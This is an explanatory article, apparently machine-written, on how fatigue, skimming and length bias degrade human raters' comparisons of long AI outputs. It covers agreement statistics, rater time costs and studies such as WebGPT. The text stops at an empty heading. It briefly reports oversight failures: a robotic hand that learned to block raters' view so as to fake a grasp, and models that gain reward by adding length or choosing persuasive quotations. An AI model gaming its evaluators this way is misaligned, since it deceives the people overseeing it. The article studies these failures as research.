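# Rater Fatigue and Degraded Judgments When Comparing Long Model Outputs

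## What raters compare, and three ways their judgments get worse

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of their outputs. Developers, or the data vendors they hire, ask people called raters to read two outputs, called candidates, and record which is better. Each recorded choice is a comparison. Developers also use comparisons to test finished models against one another. In early applications of RLHF to language, a candidate was usually as short as a chat reply or a summary of a few sentences. Raters now also have to compare reports of many pages, code changes across dozens of files, and long records of the steps models took as agents.

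Suppose a retailer wants to know where to move its warehouse, and a model produces two reports. Report A is 2,800 words long and sound. Report B is 3,300 words long and covers a site that A leaves out, but two thirds of the way through, it enters a quarterly rent as the yearly rent. The site B recommends is actually far too expensive. A rater who catches the error should prefer A, but one who misses it has some reason to prefer B.

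### From judgments to a trained model

The most direct way to use people's skill is to have them write the answer. Developers then train the model to imitate this answer, called a demonstration, by raising the probability that the model gives to the words the person wrote. An expert's warehouse report would supply about 3,000 words to imitate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey of the field by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), notes that good demonstrations are slow and expensive to produce, and that qualities such as tone or harmlessness seldom have a single correct answer to copy.

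Comparisons affect the model less directly. The rater picks A or B without writing anything. Developers collect thousands of these choices and train a reward model on them. This is usually a language model whose last layer they have replaced with one that outputs a single number, the reward. A higher reward means people are more likely to prefer the output. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the original model so that its outputs get higher rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Raters need not see the outputs scored at this stage, so a mistake they made on a few thousand pairs can affect the scores of many more outputs.

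The usual link between choices and rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If the two reports have rewards r_A and r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)).

With r_A = 2 and r_B = 1, the probability that a rater picks Report A is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. Rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same probability, because the formula uses only the difference between them. Training starts with the recorded choices and adjusts the rewards to make those choices as likely as possible. If 73 of every 100 careful raters pick Report A, the best-fitting gap is about 1.

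Now suppose that half the judgments come from raters who never reach the rent table, and that 70% of these raters pick B for its wider coverage. The overall share for A drops to about 52%, and the fitted gap shrinks from 1 to about 0.06, so the reward model scores the two reports as nearly equal. More raters of the same kind would not help. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) explains that random errors average out as comparisons accumulate, but a shift that always favors the same sort of candidate remains however large the dataset grows.

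A comparison also leaves out most of what the rater noticed. Some interfaces ask how much better the winner is, on a five- or eight-point scale, but Nathan Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers commonly reduce the answer to a win or loss before training. A rater who found the wrong rent and a rater who disliked B's headings then produce the same label. The label also doesn't show whether the winner was good, only that the rater judged it better than the alternative.

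### Is judging easier than doing?

The case for comparisons depends on the generator–verifier gap, the difference in difficulty between producing good work and recognizing it. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explicitly assumed that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. "Easier" could mean less labor, less effort or fewer insights. If the assumption holds, people can train a model to do things they cannot do themselves. Demonstrations are much less likely to achieve this, because a model that imitates someone's reports will tend to write reports about as good as that person's.

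Leike gave a fuller defense four years later in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He pointed out that spectators who could never play professionally can tell who is winning a match, and that shoppers can compare phones they could not build. A paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS takes perhaps a thousand hours to write and about twelve hours to review, yet separate committees agree on 77% of accept-or-reject decisions.

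But these judgments are easy because a match has a scoreboard and a phone's bad battery becomes obvious after a few days of use. A report has no such signal, so someone has to read its table carefully to notice that the rent is wrong. Leike concedes exceptions that look rather like this one: buyers cannot judge nutritional supplements without laboratory equipment, and a reviewer who is not allowed to run a piece of code might find it easier to rewrite the code than to find a hidden flaw in it.

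*The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes three gaps between judging and producing in the literature on language models: factual (picking a name from a list is easier than recalling it), computational (checking a solution is easier than finding it) and aesthetic (a model can prefer better writing than it can produce). Comparing long reports involves all three at once, and the gap can be wide for polish but narrow for the error that decides the comparison. For example, a rater may see within a minute that B reads better and still miss that its rent is off by a factor of four.

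Longer outputs also take more time to judge. Liu and colleagues are surely right that comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one from scratch, and for a 3,000-word report it probably still saves a lot of time. But the rater has to read both candidates, which here total 6,100 words. At 240 words a minute that takes about 25 minutes, before any checking against the lease, and the rater must remember A's figures while reading B. This work produces a single choice, and whether that choice is worth having depends on how long the rater took, how often such raters are right and how long it would have taken to write or correct an answer instead.

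### Workload, skimming and fatigue

People use "fatigue" for at least three problems that can occur when raters judge long outputs. These problems have different causes and need different remedies. For example, shorter shifts won't help if a rater already skims the first pair of the morning.

One of them is more work per item. A longer pair takes more time and memory to compare, whether the rater is fresh or tired, so the recorded time rises in step with word count. Accuracy may hold steady. A rater who spends 40 minutes on the warehouse reports and correctly picks A has still made a good judgment. If memory is the bottleneck, accuracy falls with length and recovers when raters can take notes or see the matching passages side by side.

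Skimming means judging a candidate without reading all of it, and raters can do it without being tired. Pay may be the reason. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observe that employers often pay raters per example, which gives them a reason to cut corners. They also compare limited attention to a blocked view. In one experiment they describe, people trained a robotic hand to grasp an object by judging flat images of it, and the hand learned to block their view of the object because they could not tell this from a real grasp. Similarly, a rater who stops at the summary doesn't see B's rent table and can't take it into account.

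Reading time that stops rising as candidates get longer is a sign of skimming. A sharper test is to plant an error, putting the wrong rent in the opening paragraph for some raters and deep in the report for others, and compare how many in each group find it. Raters need to mark the error as well as choose a winner, because the choice alone wouldn't distinguish skimming from the "prefix bias" Lambert describes, in which the beginning of an answer has too much influence on the choice. A rater with this bias could read every word, find the deep error, and still give it too little weight.

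Fatigue proper is a decline in care or accuracy as one rater's session goes on. To detect it, researchers can randomly assign raters to see the same pair either early or late in their sessions. Since both groups see the same pair, the reports themselves cannot explain why the early group finds the wrong rent and the late group misses it. Faster judgments late in the day are weak evidence of fatigue, because raters also speed up with practice. Fatigue is harder to detect in data that did not come from an experiment. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, who mainly study the strain of distressing material, propose an audit but report no measurements. Their list of controls also applies to fatigue, since the prompt topics, model version and rating instructions can all change during the period under study. They add that datasets often include timestamps but do not reliably identify the rater, which researchers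 would need to follow one person through a day.

The effects also compound, since long pairs may tire people sooner and tired people may skim. An experiment can separate them by varying pair length and position in the session independently. Poor accuracy on long pairs from the first item suggests workload or skimming, while a drop late in the session on pairs of every length suggests fatigue. If accuracy drops only on long pairs late in the session, raters can probably handle long pairs until they tire.

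A missed error does not by itself show that a rater's judgment got worse in any of these three ways. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people judging model-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. Some of them may have skimmed anyway, but some errors are just hard to see.

### When longer really is better

Suppose that most raters choose Report B. This may be length bias, which means favoring the longer candidate by more than its quality warrants, but B also covers an extra site, which a retailer might reasonably want. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews research finding that raters tend to pick the longer response across several ways of collecting preferences. Length bias would produce that pattern, but so would careful rating if longer answers were usually more complete.

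*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) shows that length and score can be strongly correlated without any bias toward length. AI judges (language models in the rater's place) graded exam answers against a rubric, a fixed scoring standard. Within a given question, longer answers scored higher, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.74 for every judge, but the longer answers also met more of the criteria. The answers came from two families of models, and although one family wrote more than twice as much as the other, their average scores were practically equal, at 0.875 and 0.868. The answers were short and the judges had an official solution in most cases, so the finding is weak evidence about people comparing two long reports with no answer key.

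Changing the length deliberately is more informative. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had lawyers compare legal documents that a model had written to different standards of quality. The better documents were also longer. The researchers then regenerated the weaker documents to be longer than the better ones and collected 300 new comparisons. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better documents was associated with length, assuming that extra length helps a good document as much as being shorter hurts it. They decline to call this bias, because thorough legal work may need the extra words and the regenerated documents may have gained some substance as well as length.

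The test for the warehouse reports would be to pad A with restatements until it passes 3,300 words. Any votes A gains would be due to length bias, since the padding adds no information for the retailer. The distinction matters for training because a reward model compresses helpfulness, honesty, format, length and much else into a single number, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF. If longer answers score higher, a model in training can raise its score by adding words, which is easier than checking a rent.

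### Agreement and accuracy

Developers seldom know which candidate is truly better, so they often fall back on agreement: how often two raters, or one rater on two occasions, give the same judgment. Casper and colleagues report rates between 63% and 77% from three well-known RLHF projects, some between raters and some between raters and researchers. These figures need a baseline, because two people flipping coins would agree on half of all pairs. Cohen's kappa, which *Counting on Consensus* (2026) describes as one of the most commonly used measures, supplies one:

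kappa = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e),

where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If chance agreement is 50%, rates of 63% and 77% become kappas of 0.26 and 0.54.

Correcting for chance agreement can lower the score drastically when one label is rare. *BAIT* (2026) reports that two annotators looked for a "bandwagon" cue in 50 news articles and agreed on 45 of them (90%). One had marked the cue in three articles and the other in four, so they would have agreed on 87% by chance, and kappa was only 0.23. The totals imply that both annotators marked the cue in only one article.

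Raters can disagree without being careless. One may care most about coverage and another about the rent, and if the instructions do not rank the two, both have done their job. High agreement can be more misleading. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) warns that annotators can be perfectly reliable while sharing the same bias, and kappa offers less protection than its reputation suggests. If two raters read nothing and independently pick the longer report 80% of the time, they will agree on 68% of pairs. If the software shuffles the reports and records each choice as "left" or "right", chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.36, which looks like modest but real shared judgment. If it records the same choices as "longer" or "shorter", chance agreement is 68% and kappa is zero. Raters who always pick the longer report would score a perfect 1 under the left–right coding.

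So if five raters skim the warehouse reports and choose B, a sixth who reads as far as the rent table and chooses A will look unreliable, and a vendor that screens its staff by agreement may dismiss that rater. Mixing in items with known answers helps protect against this. Lin did this for AI judges by adding blank answer sheets and official solutions, and looked at agreement only after confirming that the judges had scored nearly all of these correctly. For human raters, researchers could use a pair of reports in which they had planted an error.

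## Book summaries and web answers: how long writing and comparing took

Developers seldom publish how long their raters take, but OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported times for both demonstrations and comparisons in two 2021 projects. Each team trained versions of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. The outputs were short by today's standards, but raters still had a lot to read: passages from novels in one project and excerpts from web pages in the other.

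### Summarizing novels one passage at a time

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained a model to summarize books, mostly novels, that averaged over 100,000 words. Software cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 450 words (600 tokens). The model summarized each passage, then summarized those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. Raters worked on a single step at a time. They read the text for that step and either wrote a summary (a demonstration) or chose between two of the model's summaries (a comparison).

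For passages at the bottom of the tree, the researchers estimated 2.5 minutes to read the passage, 4 minutes to write a summary and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries. A demonstration therefore took 6.5 minutes and a single comparison took 4, about 40% less. These times are long enough for careful work. At 240 words a minute, a rater can read 600 words in 2.5 minutes, enough for the passage and some of the earlier summaries that came with it. Two summaries of the maximum length contain about 190 words, so a rater who reads both has around 40 seconds of the 1.5 minutes left to decide. Because these times are averages, a few raters may still have skimmed.

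Raters spent most of a comparison's 4 minutes reading the passage, so the researchers had them make more than one comparison per reading. Typically the model produced three summaries, A, B and C, and the rater compared A with B, B with C, and A with C. Spreading the reading time over three comparisons brought it down to about 0.8 minutes each, and the total to 2.3 minutes per comparison, which is nearly three times as fast as writing a demonstration.

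The measured time was even lower, at 1.8 minutes. Wu and colleagues suggest that raters saved time because each summary appeared in two of the three pairs. This overlap also makes the third answer partly redundant, because a consistent rater who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Three summaries have only six possible orders, so the three comparisons carry at most log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits of information, while three unrelated choices could carry 3 bits.

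Having people read a passage once for several summaries worked less well for demonstrations. The researchers briefly asked people to write several summaries of the same passage at different lengths, but gave up because the results were very similar. Unlike a model, which can easily produce three different candidates, a person who has just summarized a passage tends to write much the same thing again.

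The ratio stayed about the same higher up the tree, where raters had more to read. Writing a demonstration generally took 10 to 15 minutes, as did making a set of three comparisons.

### What an hour of each taught the model

Three comparisons take as long as writing one demonstration, but they could still provide less information. A choice between two candidates carries at most one bit, and Wu and colleagues estimate that it carries less than one in practice, compared with potentially thousands for a demonstration.

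The researchers tested the trade-off between demonstrations and comparisons on passage summaries, using a fairly small version of the model. They trained some copies only to imitate demonstrations. They trained others to imitate a smaller number, then used reinforcement learning on about as many comparisons. The same trained raters supplied both kinds of data, which makes the test fairer than an earlier OpenAI project whose human-written summaries came from Reddit and were often poor.

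A model trained on 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 demonstrations. A model trained on 10,000 of each clearly outperformed one trained on 20,000 demonstrations. The mixtures also took less rater time, because each demonstration took 6.5 minutes and each comparison took 1.8. The smaller mixture took about 690 hours, compared with about 1,080 for 10,000 demonstrations, and the larger took about 1,380 hours, compared with about 2,170 for 20,000 demonstrations.

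Comparison labels can do this even though each carries less than a bit of information, probably because most of the information in a demonstration specifies one person's exact wording, which the model doesn't need to copy. Raters compare the model's own outputs, so their labels focus on differences the model can still get wrong. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, but it does show diminishing returns to imitation. Every model that learned from comparisons had already learned from at least 5,000 demonstrations.

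Later work supports that order. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) divided a fixed budget between demonstrations and preference data, across more than 1,000 training runs on four tasks. Below about 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone did best. The best share of preference data grew with the budget, but leaving out demonstrations entirely hurt performance, especially in mathematics. The main experiments assumed that both kinds of example cost the same, so cheaper comparisons would strengthen the case for preference data at large budgets. The 1,000-example threshold may not apply to long reports, since the tasks were ones like short summaries and school mathematics.

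### What splitting a long task costs

Without the tree, someone would have had to read the whole book. Reading took raters over 12 hours on average, and writing a summary took more than an hour. Together, that is over 50 times as long as one small task. Wu and colleagues calculate that raters could have summarized at most 2,000 books in the time needed for 100,000 small demonstrations and comparisons.

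For the final test, two raters read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and scored the model's. They agreed nearly 80% of the time about which model summaries were better. Such tests remain expensive. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) cites a 2024 project in which annotation cost $200 to $250 and took 10 hours per book, not counting reading time.

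Splitting the task also changes what raters judge. To keep each judgment short, the researchers told raters to check a summary only against the text in front of them, even when that text was a summary by the model. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand for a dance. The model, which saw only that passage, reported a marriage proposal. Under the instructions, a rater one level up should have accepted the proposal as fact. Raters could then judge every higher-level summary correctly, and the final summary would still be wrong.

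The scores are consistent with errors building up this way. Raters scored summaries of full books significantly lower than summaries at any individual step. Just over 5% of the best model's book summaries earned 6 out of 7, and on average the model's summaries were much worse than the human-written ones.

Raters also agreed with each other less when they found the input summaries less coherent. Wu and colleagues suggest this may be one reason training on the whole tree did no better than training on its first branch. The researchers liked the idea of letting raters consult the original book, which might have helped, but their models could process only 2,048 tokens at once and the lookups would have made the raters' work harder.

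Some qualities of a book are lost when it is split into chapters. If resentment between two characters builds through dozens of small details, each may be too minor for a chapter summary, and a rater who sees only the chapter summaries cannot notice that the theme is missing. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) states that, in general, splitting is useful as long as people can judge each piece correctly more easily than the whole. For open-ended research questions, some pieces may remain so hard that experts disagree about them. Mistakes in related pieces may also be correlated, so someone who treats the pieces as independent evidence will be too confident in the combined result.

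The warehouse reports fall in between. One rater could check the rent table against the lease without reading anything else, and would probably do it better than someone working through both reports. But someone still has to judge whether the retailer should choose the site, which depends on rent, location and everything else taken together.

Splitting a long text can work very well when the task concerns only part of it. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) describes a test in which each summary answers a question about one part of a book. An AI judge checks the summary against a chunk of about 4,000 tokens instead of the full text, which can be as long as 114,000 tokens. The judge agreed with experts more than 90% of the time, at up to 25 times lower cost.

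### A budget for each summary

Splitting the books kept the source text short, but raters might still have favored the longer of two summaries. Wu and colleagues asked them to treat each summary's length as a budget. If A had 100 tokens and B had 200, raters were to judge which made better use of its length. They also capped summaries of passages at 128 tokens and summaries of other summaries at 192 or 384.

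They found that length had an insignificant effect overall, whereas the earlier Reddit project had to correct for it. The instruction and the caps applied together, so it is hard to say which of them explains the difference. The budget question isn't always the right one, since a reader may want the extra material, such as the additional site in the longer warehouse report.

### Answers with references

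The second project, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), had a task that was harder to split. It trained GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web through a text-only browser. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The model collected quotations as it browsed, then wrote an answer of about a paragraph that cited them. People took about 15 minutes on average to demonstrate the same task in a similar browser, and about 10 minutes to compare two of the model's answers.

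The comparison procedure had seven steps:

1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense or should not have an answer.
2. Read the first answer and its references.
3. Rate how trustworthy those references are.
4. Mark how well supported and how relevant each claim in the answer is.
5. Do the same for the second answer.
6. Compare the two on unsupported and irrelevant information, usefulness and coherence.
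7. Weigh everything up and give an overall rating on a five-point scale.

For most of the project, raters had to complete every step in only 10% of comparisons. In the rest, only the overall rating was required. The 10-minute average therefore includes comparisons in which raters may have skipped steps, and the full procedure may well have taken longer.

Raters checked whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported each claim, which is easier than researching the facts themselves and leaves less room for disagreement. If the warehouse report had quoted the lease, this check could have exposed the quarterly rent. But the check also rewards a model for picking whatever quotations raters will find convincing, as Nakano and colleagues acknowledge.

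Pairs of raters agreed 73% of the time, and researchers agreed with raters 74% of the time. A comparison counted as half an agreement when only one person declared a tie. Most raters had at least an undergraduate degree. The team paid them by the hour, which removes one of the incentives to rush that Casper and colleagues describe.

The researchers used only the overall rating for training and merged "much better" with "better". They also tried training the reward model to predict some of the raters' other answers, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy. The marks on individual claims did not directly train the model, though they may have made raters more careful.

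More recent work suggests that such marks can be valuable if developers use them differently. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), raters highlighted parts of two long answers that they liked or disliked and gave reasons. A model then rewrote the disliked parts one by one, and the researchers trained it to prefer each new version to the one before. Choosing a winner took 419 seconds per pair. Adding highlights and reasons raised this to only 455 seconds, 9% more, presumably because raters had already read the answers. In human evaluations, the resulting model scored 169 Elo points above one trained on ordinary comparisons. The 95% interval ran from 4 to 247 points, so the size of the gain is quite uncertain, and the experiment used a small model.

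### Did WebGPT beat its teachers?

Nakano and colleagues collected about 6,200 demonstrations and 21,500 comparisons. At the average time for each task, the demonstrations took around 1,550 hours and the comparisons around 3,600. Each comparison was quicker than a demonstration, but comparisons took more than twice as much rater time in total.

This did improve the answers. The best system wrote 64 answers to each question and submitted the one that the reward model scored highest. Raters preferred its answers to the imitation-only model's 68% of the time, and to the demonstrators' 56% of the time, counting ties as half. Imitation alone would not normally exceed 50% against the demonstrators, so the comparisons seem to have made the system's answers somewhat better than theirs.

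Some of the gain came from having 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning against the same reward model, with a single attempt per question, beat imitation alone only 58% of the time. The 56% measures what raters preferred under WebGPT's rules. This is not quite the same as accuracy, because the researchers found that raters had trouble spotting subtle fabrications.

### Why the saving shrank from threefold to 1.5-fold

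Comparisons were nearly three times as fast as demonstrations for book passages but only 1.5 times as fast for web answers. Shared reading explains most of this gap, rather than web answers being harder to judge. Without shared reading, a book comparison would have taken 4 minutes, compared with 6.5 for a demonstration, making it only 1.6 times as fast.

A rater had to read a passage only once to judge any number of its summaries. WebGPT's answers to the same question each came with their own references, so a rater had more to read for every new pair. Nakano and colleagues could have saved some reading by having raters rank three answers at a time, since each answer would then have counted in two comparisons, but raters would still have had to read the third answer and its references.

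The warehouse reports are more like WebGPT's answers. The retailer's question takes seconds to read and nearly all the work is in the candidates, so there is little reading to share.

### How developers supervise long outputs now

People still compare long outputs, especially to test finished systems. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had experts rank three research reports at a time, which took 45 to 50 minutes, or about 16 minutes for each of the three pairs. Two experts gave the same verdict on 55.0% of pairs. This is well below WebGPT's 73%, but it counts a tie against a win as a full disagreement. They also report 82.9% with half credit for such cases, but half credit could raise 55.0% to at most 77.5%, so the figure may reflect full credit. They conclude that these rankings are better for comparing whole systems than for assessing single reports.

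Training has moved further from the 2021 methods. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) covers a model that browses the web, as WebGPT did, but writes long reports rather than paragraphs. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks with either a correct answer or a rubric, and an AI judge graded the responses, so nobody has to read two reports to produce each training signal.

Human comparisons can still shape the rubrics. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected expert judgments on over 5,000 pairs of reports, with at least three experts per pair. They used the judgments to train a model that writes a rubric for any new question, and an AI judge then scores reports against it. If the experts spent the advised 10 to 15 minutes on each pair, the judgments took at least 2,500 to 3,750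 hours, about as long as WebGPT's comparisons. However, the trained model can keep writing rubrics for new questions without more human reading.

The original judgments still depend on how thoroughly the experts read. Lv and colleagues told them to read both reports in full and then again side by side, and flagged any comparison that took under 3 minutes. But reading the two warehouse reports even once would take more than 15 minutes.

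Scores from the resulting rubrics favored the experts' choice in about 66% of new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers had deliberately kept pairs of similar quality, which made the experts' choice harder to predict. They had also removed reports with evident factual errors before the experts saw them, so the figure is weak evidence of whether the method would catch an error such as a wrong rent. The rubric writer receives only the question, so it can require accurate costs, but the AI judge still has to find the mistake in the table.

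## Judging speed, skimming and fatigue over a session

Developers usually can't see whether a rater read both candidates, but their software can record how long each judgment took. Lv and colleagues used these times to flag report comparisons that took under 3 minutes. A very short time can rule out a full reading, but a longer one is harder to interpret because the rater may have been reading carefully, hesitating or taking a break.

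### Forty-six seconds for 500 words

In *Howzat?* (2024), Brown, Weill-Tessier and colleagues asked Java teachers to compare hints for students who were stuck on a programming problem. For each of four pieces of student code, the researchers collected 20 hints from language models and 5 from experienced teachers. Each judge worked on one piece of code and made about 31 comparisons without knowing where the hints came from. The judges were unpaid volunteers, so they had no financial reason to rush.

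The median time was about 75 seconds for the first comparison and 50 for the second. It then fell gradually from around 40 seconds to around 20. The researchers also estimated how the time depended on the combined length of the two hints. The last column below shows how long a full reading would take at 238 words a minute, the average speed they cite for non-fiction.

| Words in both hints | Average time to choose | Time to read both |
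|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28 seconds | 25 seconds |
| 200 | 31 seconds | 50 seconds |
| 300 | 36 seconds | 76 seconds |
| 400 | 41 seconds | 101 seconds |
| 500 | 46 seconds | 126 seconds |

Judges took only 18 seconds longer when the length rose from 100 words to 500, although reading 400 more words takes over a minute and a half. Brown and colleagues conclude that the judges probably did not read most of the hints in full.

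They still defend the judgments, arguing that a teacher can see at a glance that a hint is too long for a struggling student, and that teachers are probably good at skimming complex text. The judges also saw the same hints several times and may have recognized them.

Recognizing repeated hints could explain most of the gap. The 31 comparisons had 62 places for a hint but only 25 different hints, so each appeared about 2.5 times on average. A judge who read every hint once and remembered it perfectly would need only 40% of the full reading time, or about 51 seconds for a 500-word pair, which is close to the 46 seconds measured. That leaves no time to decide, so some skimming still seems likely. However, the falling times need not be a sign of boredom, since both hints were new in the first comparison and few were new by the last. A rater who sees each warehouse report only once could not save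 time this way.

The researchers checked whether judges had taken the task seriously. The split between left and right choices differed from chance by an amount just short of significance (p = 0.06), so there was no clear sign that judges were clicking the same button repeatedly. Faster judges were no more likely than slower ones to disagree with their colleagues (p = 0.693), but with about 35 judges, this test could have missed a modest link between speed and disagreement.

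Judges who glanced at each pair and picked the shorter hint would also pass both checks. At these speeds the whole task took less than 20 minutes, too short to reveal much about fatigue in a working day.

### Which words raters skip

*Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale* (2024) describes skimming as a strategic, selective way of reading that requires focused attention. If so, raters may skim less well as they tire.

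de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded what raters skipped. They blurred the text on the screen, so that people had to move the mouse over words to read them. Each of 300 people compared 10 pairs of chatbot answers, with about 360 words to read per pair, including the prompt. They rarely skipped the opening words of an answer but skipped more and more toward the end, especially in the answer they rejected.

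The researchers suspect that people recognize the worse answer early and stop reading it. People may also reject an answer because they never reached its best part. But in the warehouse example, stopping early helps Report B because its mistake comes late.

Raters who agreed with each other had read about as many of the words (58%) as raters who disagreed (57%). (Words that the mouse passed over very quickly don't count as read, so even careful readers score well below 100%.) De Langis and colleagues take this as a sign that skimming does not necessarily harm quality, but two raters who both stop halfway can agree on the wrong answer.

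Slower reading went with slightly more disagreement, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. Hard pairs probably slow raters down and make them disagree. A developer who discarded the fastest judgments would therefore not necessarily keep the most reliable ones.

de Langis and colleagues left out the longest tenth of their items. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, looked at how reading changes with length, using webcams to estimate where people were looking. With short answers, people reached the end quickly and went back over what they had read. With longer answers, they spent more of their time on the early part. Some people barely read the answers at all.

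Of the 83 workers, 39 fell below the researchers' thresholds for how much they had looked at the answers. The researchers removed 24 of these workers after checking their written summaries. Webcam tracking is imprecise, so some of the 39 may have read more than the tracking showed. The site had asked everyone to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation, but this does not ensure that they spent the time reading.

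### Does care decline during a session?

Labeling times fall early in a session so regularly that *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) analyzes the early and late phases separately. But a steady pace after that is weak evidence of continued care, since a rater can spend five minutes on a pair and take in less than they did in the same time that morning.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) used the longest texts of any study that both tracked raters' pace across a full set of AI-output comparisons and asked about fatigue. Seven students each compared 60 pairs of stories of 400 to 600 words. They took a median of 5.2 minutes per pair, enough to read both stories, and their pace stayed stable. Four reported no fatigue. Of the other three, one thought fatigue would have changed their answers and two said "maybe".

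But the students had seven days to do roughly five hours of work, so they could stop when they got tired. The study also could not detect a loss of accuracy, because the students judged which story had more psychological depth, a question with no known right answer, and any two of them chose the same story only 53.8% of the time.

*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports hourly declines in quality for side-by-side labeling. Quality fell by 0.08 an hour when raters only chose a winner, 0.06 with a five-point scale and 0.03 with the paper's own method. Each method had only five raters, so one or two unusually tireless people could account for the differences.

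In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Between March and May, their agreement (kappa) fell from 0.92 in the first batch of 500 tweets to 0.60 in the seventh. Their average run of identical labels also grew from 1.4–1.5 tweets to 1.7–1.9, with a consistent rise for two of the three. The researchers call this pattern "autopilot" labeling.

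The longer runs are only suggestive, because even a careful student would average about 1.6 tweets per run if the tweets came in random order with the dataset's final mix of labels. A batch with more neutral tweets would raise that average. The drop in kappa also didn't track speed. The students sped up most between the first two batches, when kappa was stable, and kappa fell most sharply between the fourth and fifth, after their speed had leveled off.

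Kappa depended much more on whether the students worked at the same time. It was 0.98 for tweets that all three labeled within a minute of each other and 0.65 for tweets they labeled more than a day apart. The time gaps grew as tests and deadlines approached. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who work at the same time have similar energy and read borderline cases in similar ways. The students may also have been sitting together and talking, which would partly explain the high early agreement. With three people, one fixed order of batches and no record of true answers, the study can't separate these explanations from fatigue.

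### How exam scorers test for it

Companies that score exams check raters more directly by mixing in answers that experts have already scored and comparing each rater's scores with the experts', as the Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes. If the answers appear in random order, a drop in a rater's accuracy on the pre-scored answers during the day suggests fatigue.

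*A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters* (Ling, Mollaun and Xi, 2014) compared 72 raters of spoken English tests under four schedules. The schedules differed in total scoring time per day and in how long raters worked without a break. Varying both is useful because a long day with several breaks might be less tiring than a short one with none. However, raters could forget the scoring standard while they are away, so Finn, Wendler and colleagues (2018) examined whether the time between sessions affects accuracy on essays for the GRE, a graduate admissions test.

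Some drift is small. Measurement Inc., a scoring company, studied how its raters' severity changed from one round of testing to the next. It estimated that the cumulative effect on students' scaled scores was less than one point, on scales that span 432 to 582 points. The company was studying its own work, and the study covers much longer periods than a single shift.

Comparisons should be even less sensitive to changes in severity, because a rater who becomes harsher about everything still ranks Report A and Report B in the same order. But comparisons don't protect against a rater who stops checking the tables.

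Nobody appears to have tested directly whether the same raters become less accurate over a session of judging long AI outputs. The story study used fairly similar materials, but it measured pace and how tired people said they felt. Its pairs were also shorter, at about 1,000 words, compared with 6,100 for the two warehouse reports.

### Asking the same people again

If raters change their minds without being tired, a difference between morning and afternoon judgments may not be due to fatigue. Researchers therefore need to know how often raters repeat their own choices.

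*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of how consistently people repeat their own judgments. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, and one answer in each pair drew on personal details about them. Ten people returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time, with a rate of 73.9% where they had originally called one answer "much" better and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly" better.

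A simple model helps to interpret the 68%. Suppose each person has a settled preference and picks that answer with probability q on each occasion, independently. The two choices then match with probability

q² + (1 − q)²,

which is 0.68 when q = 0.8. In other words, a single choice would reflect the person's settled preference about four times in five. If so, even a reward model that knew everyone's settled preferences would match only about 80% of the recorded choices. Some of the disagreement between raters in RLHF projects may likewise be people's inconsistency with themselves, and not a difference in taste.

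With 75 repeats, the estimate has a margin of error of at least 11 percentage points either way. A move to "about the same" would also count as a change, so fewer than 32% may have switched sides. The researchers responded by testing their reward model only on the "much better" judgments, which gave a cleaner signal but left out the close calls.

### What an explanation costs

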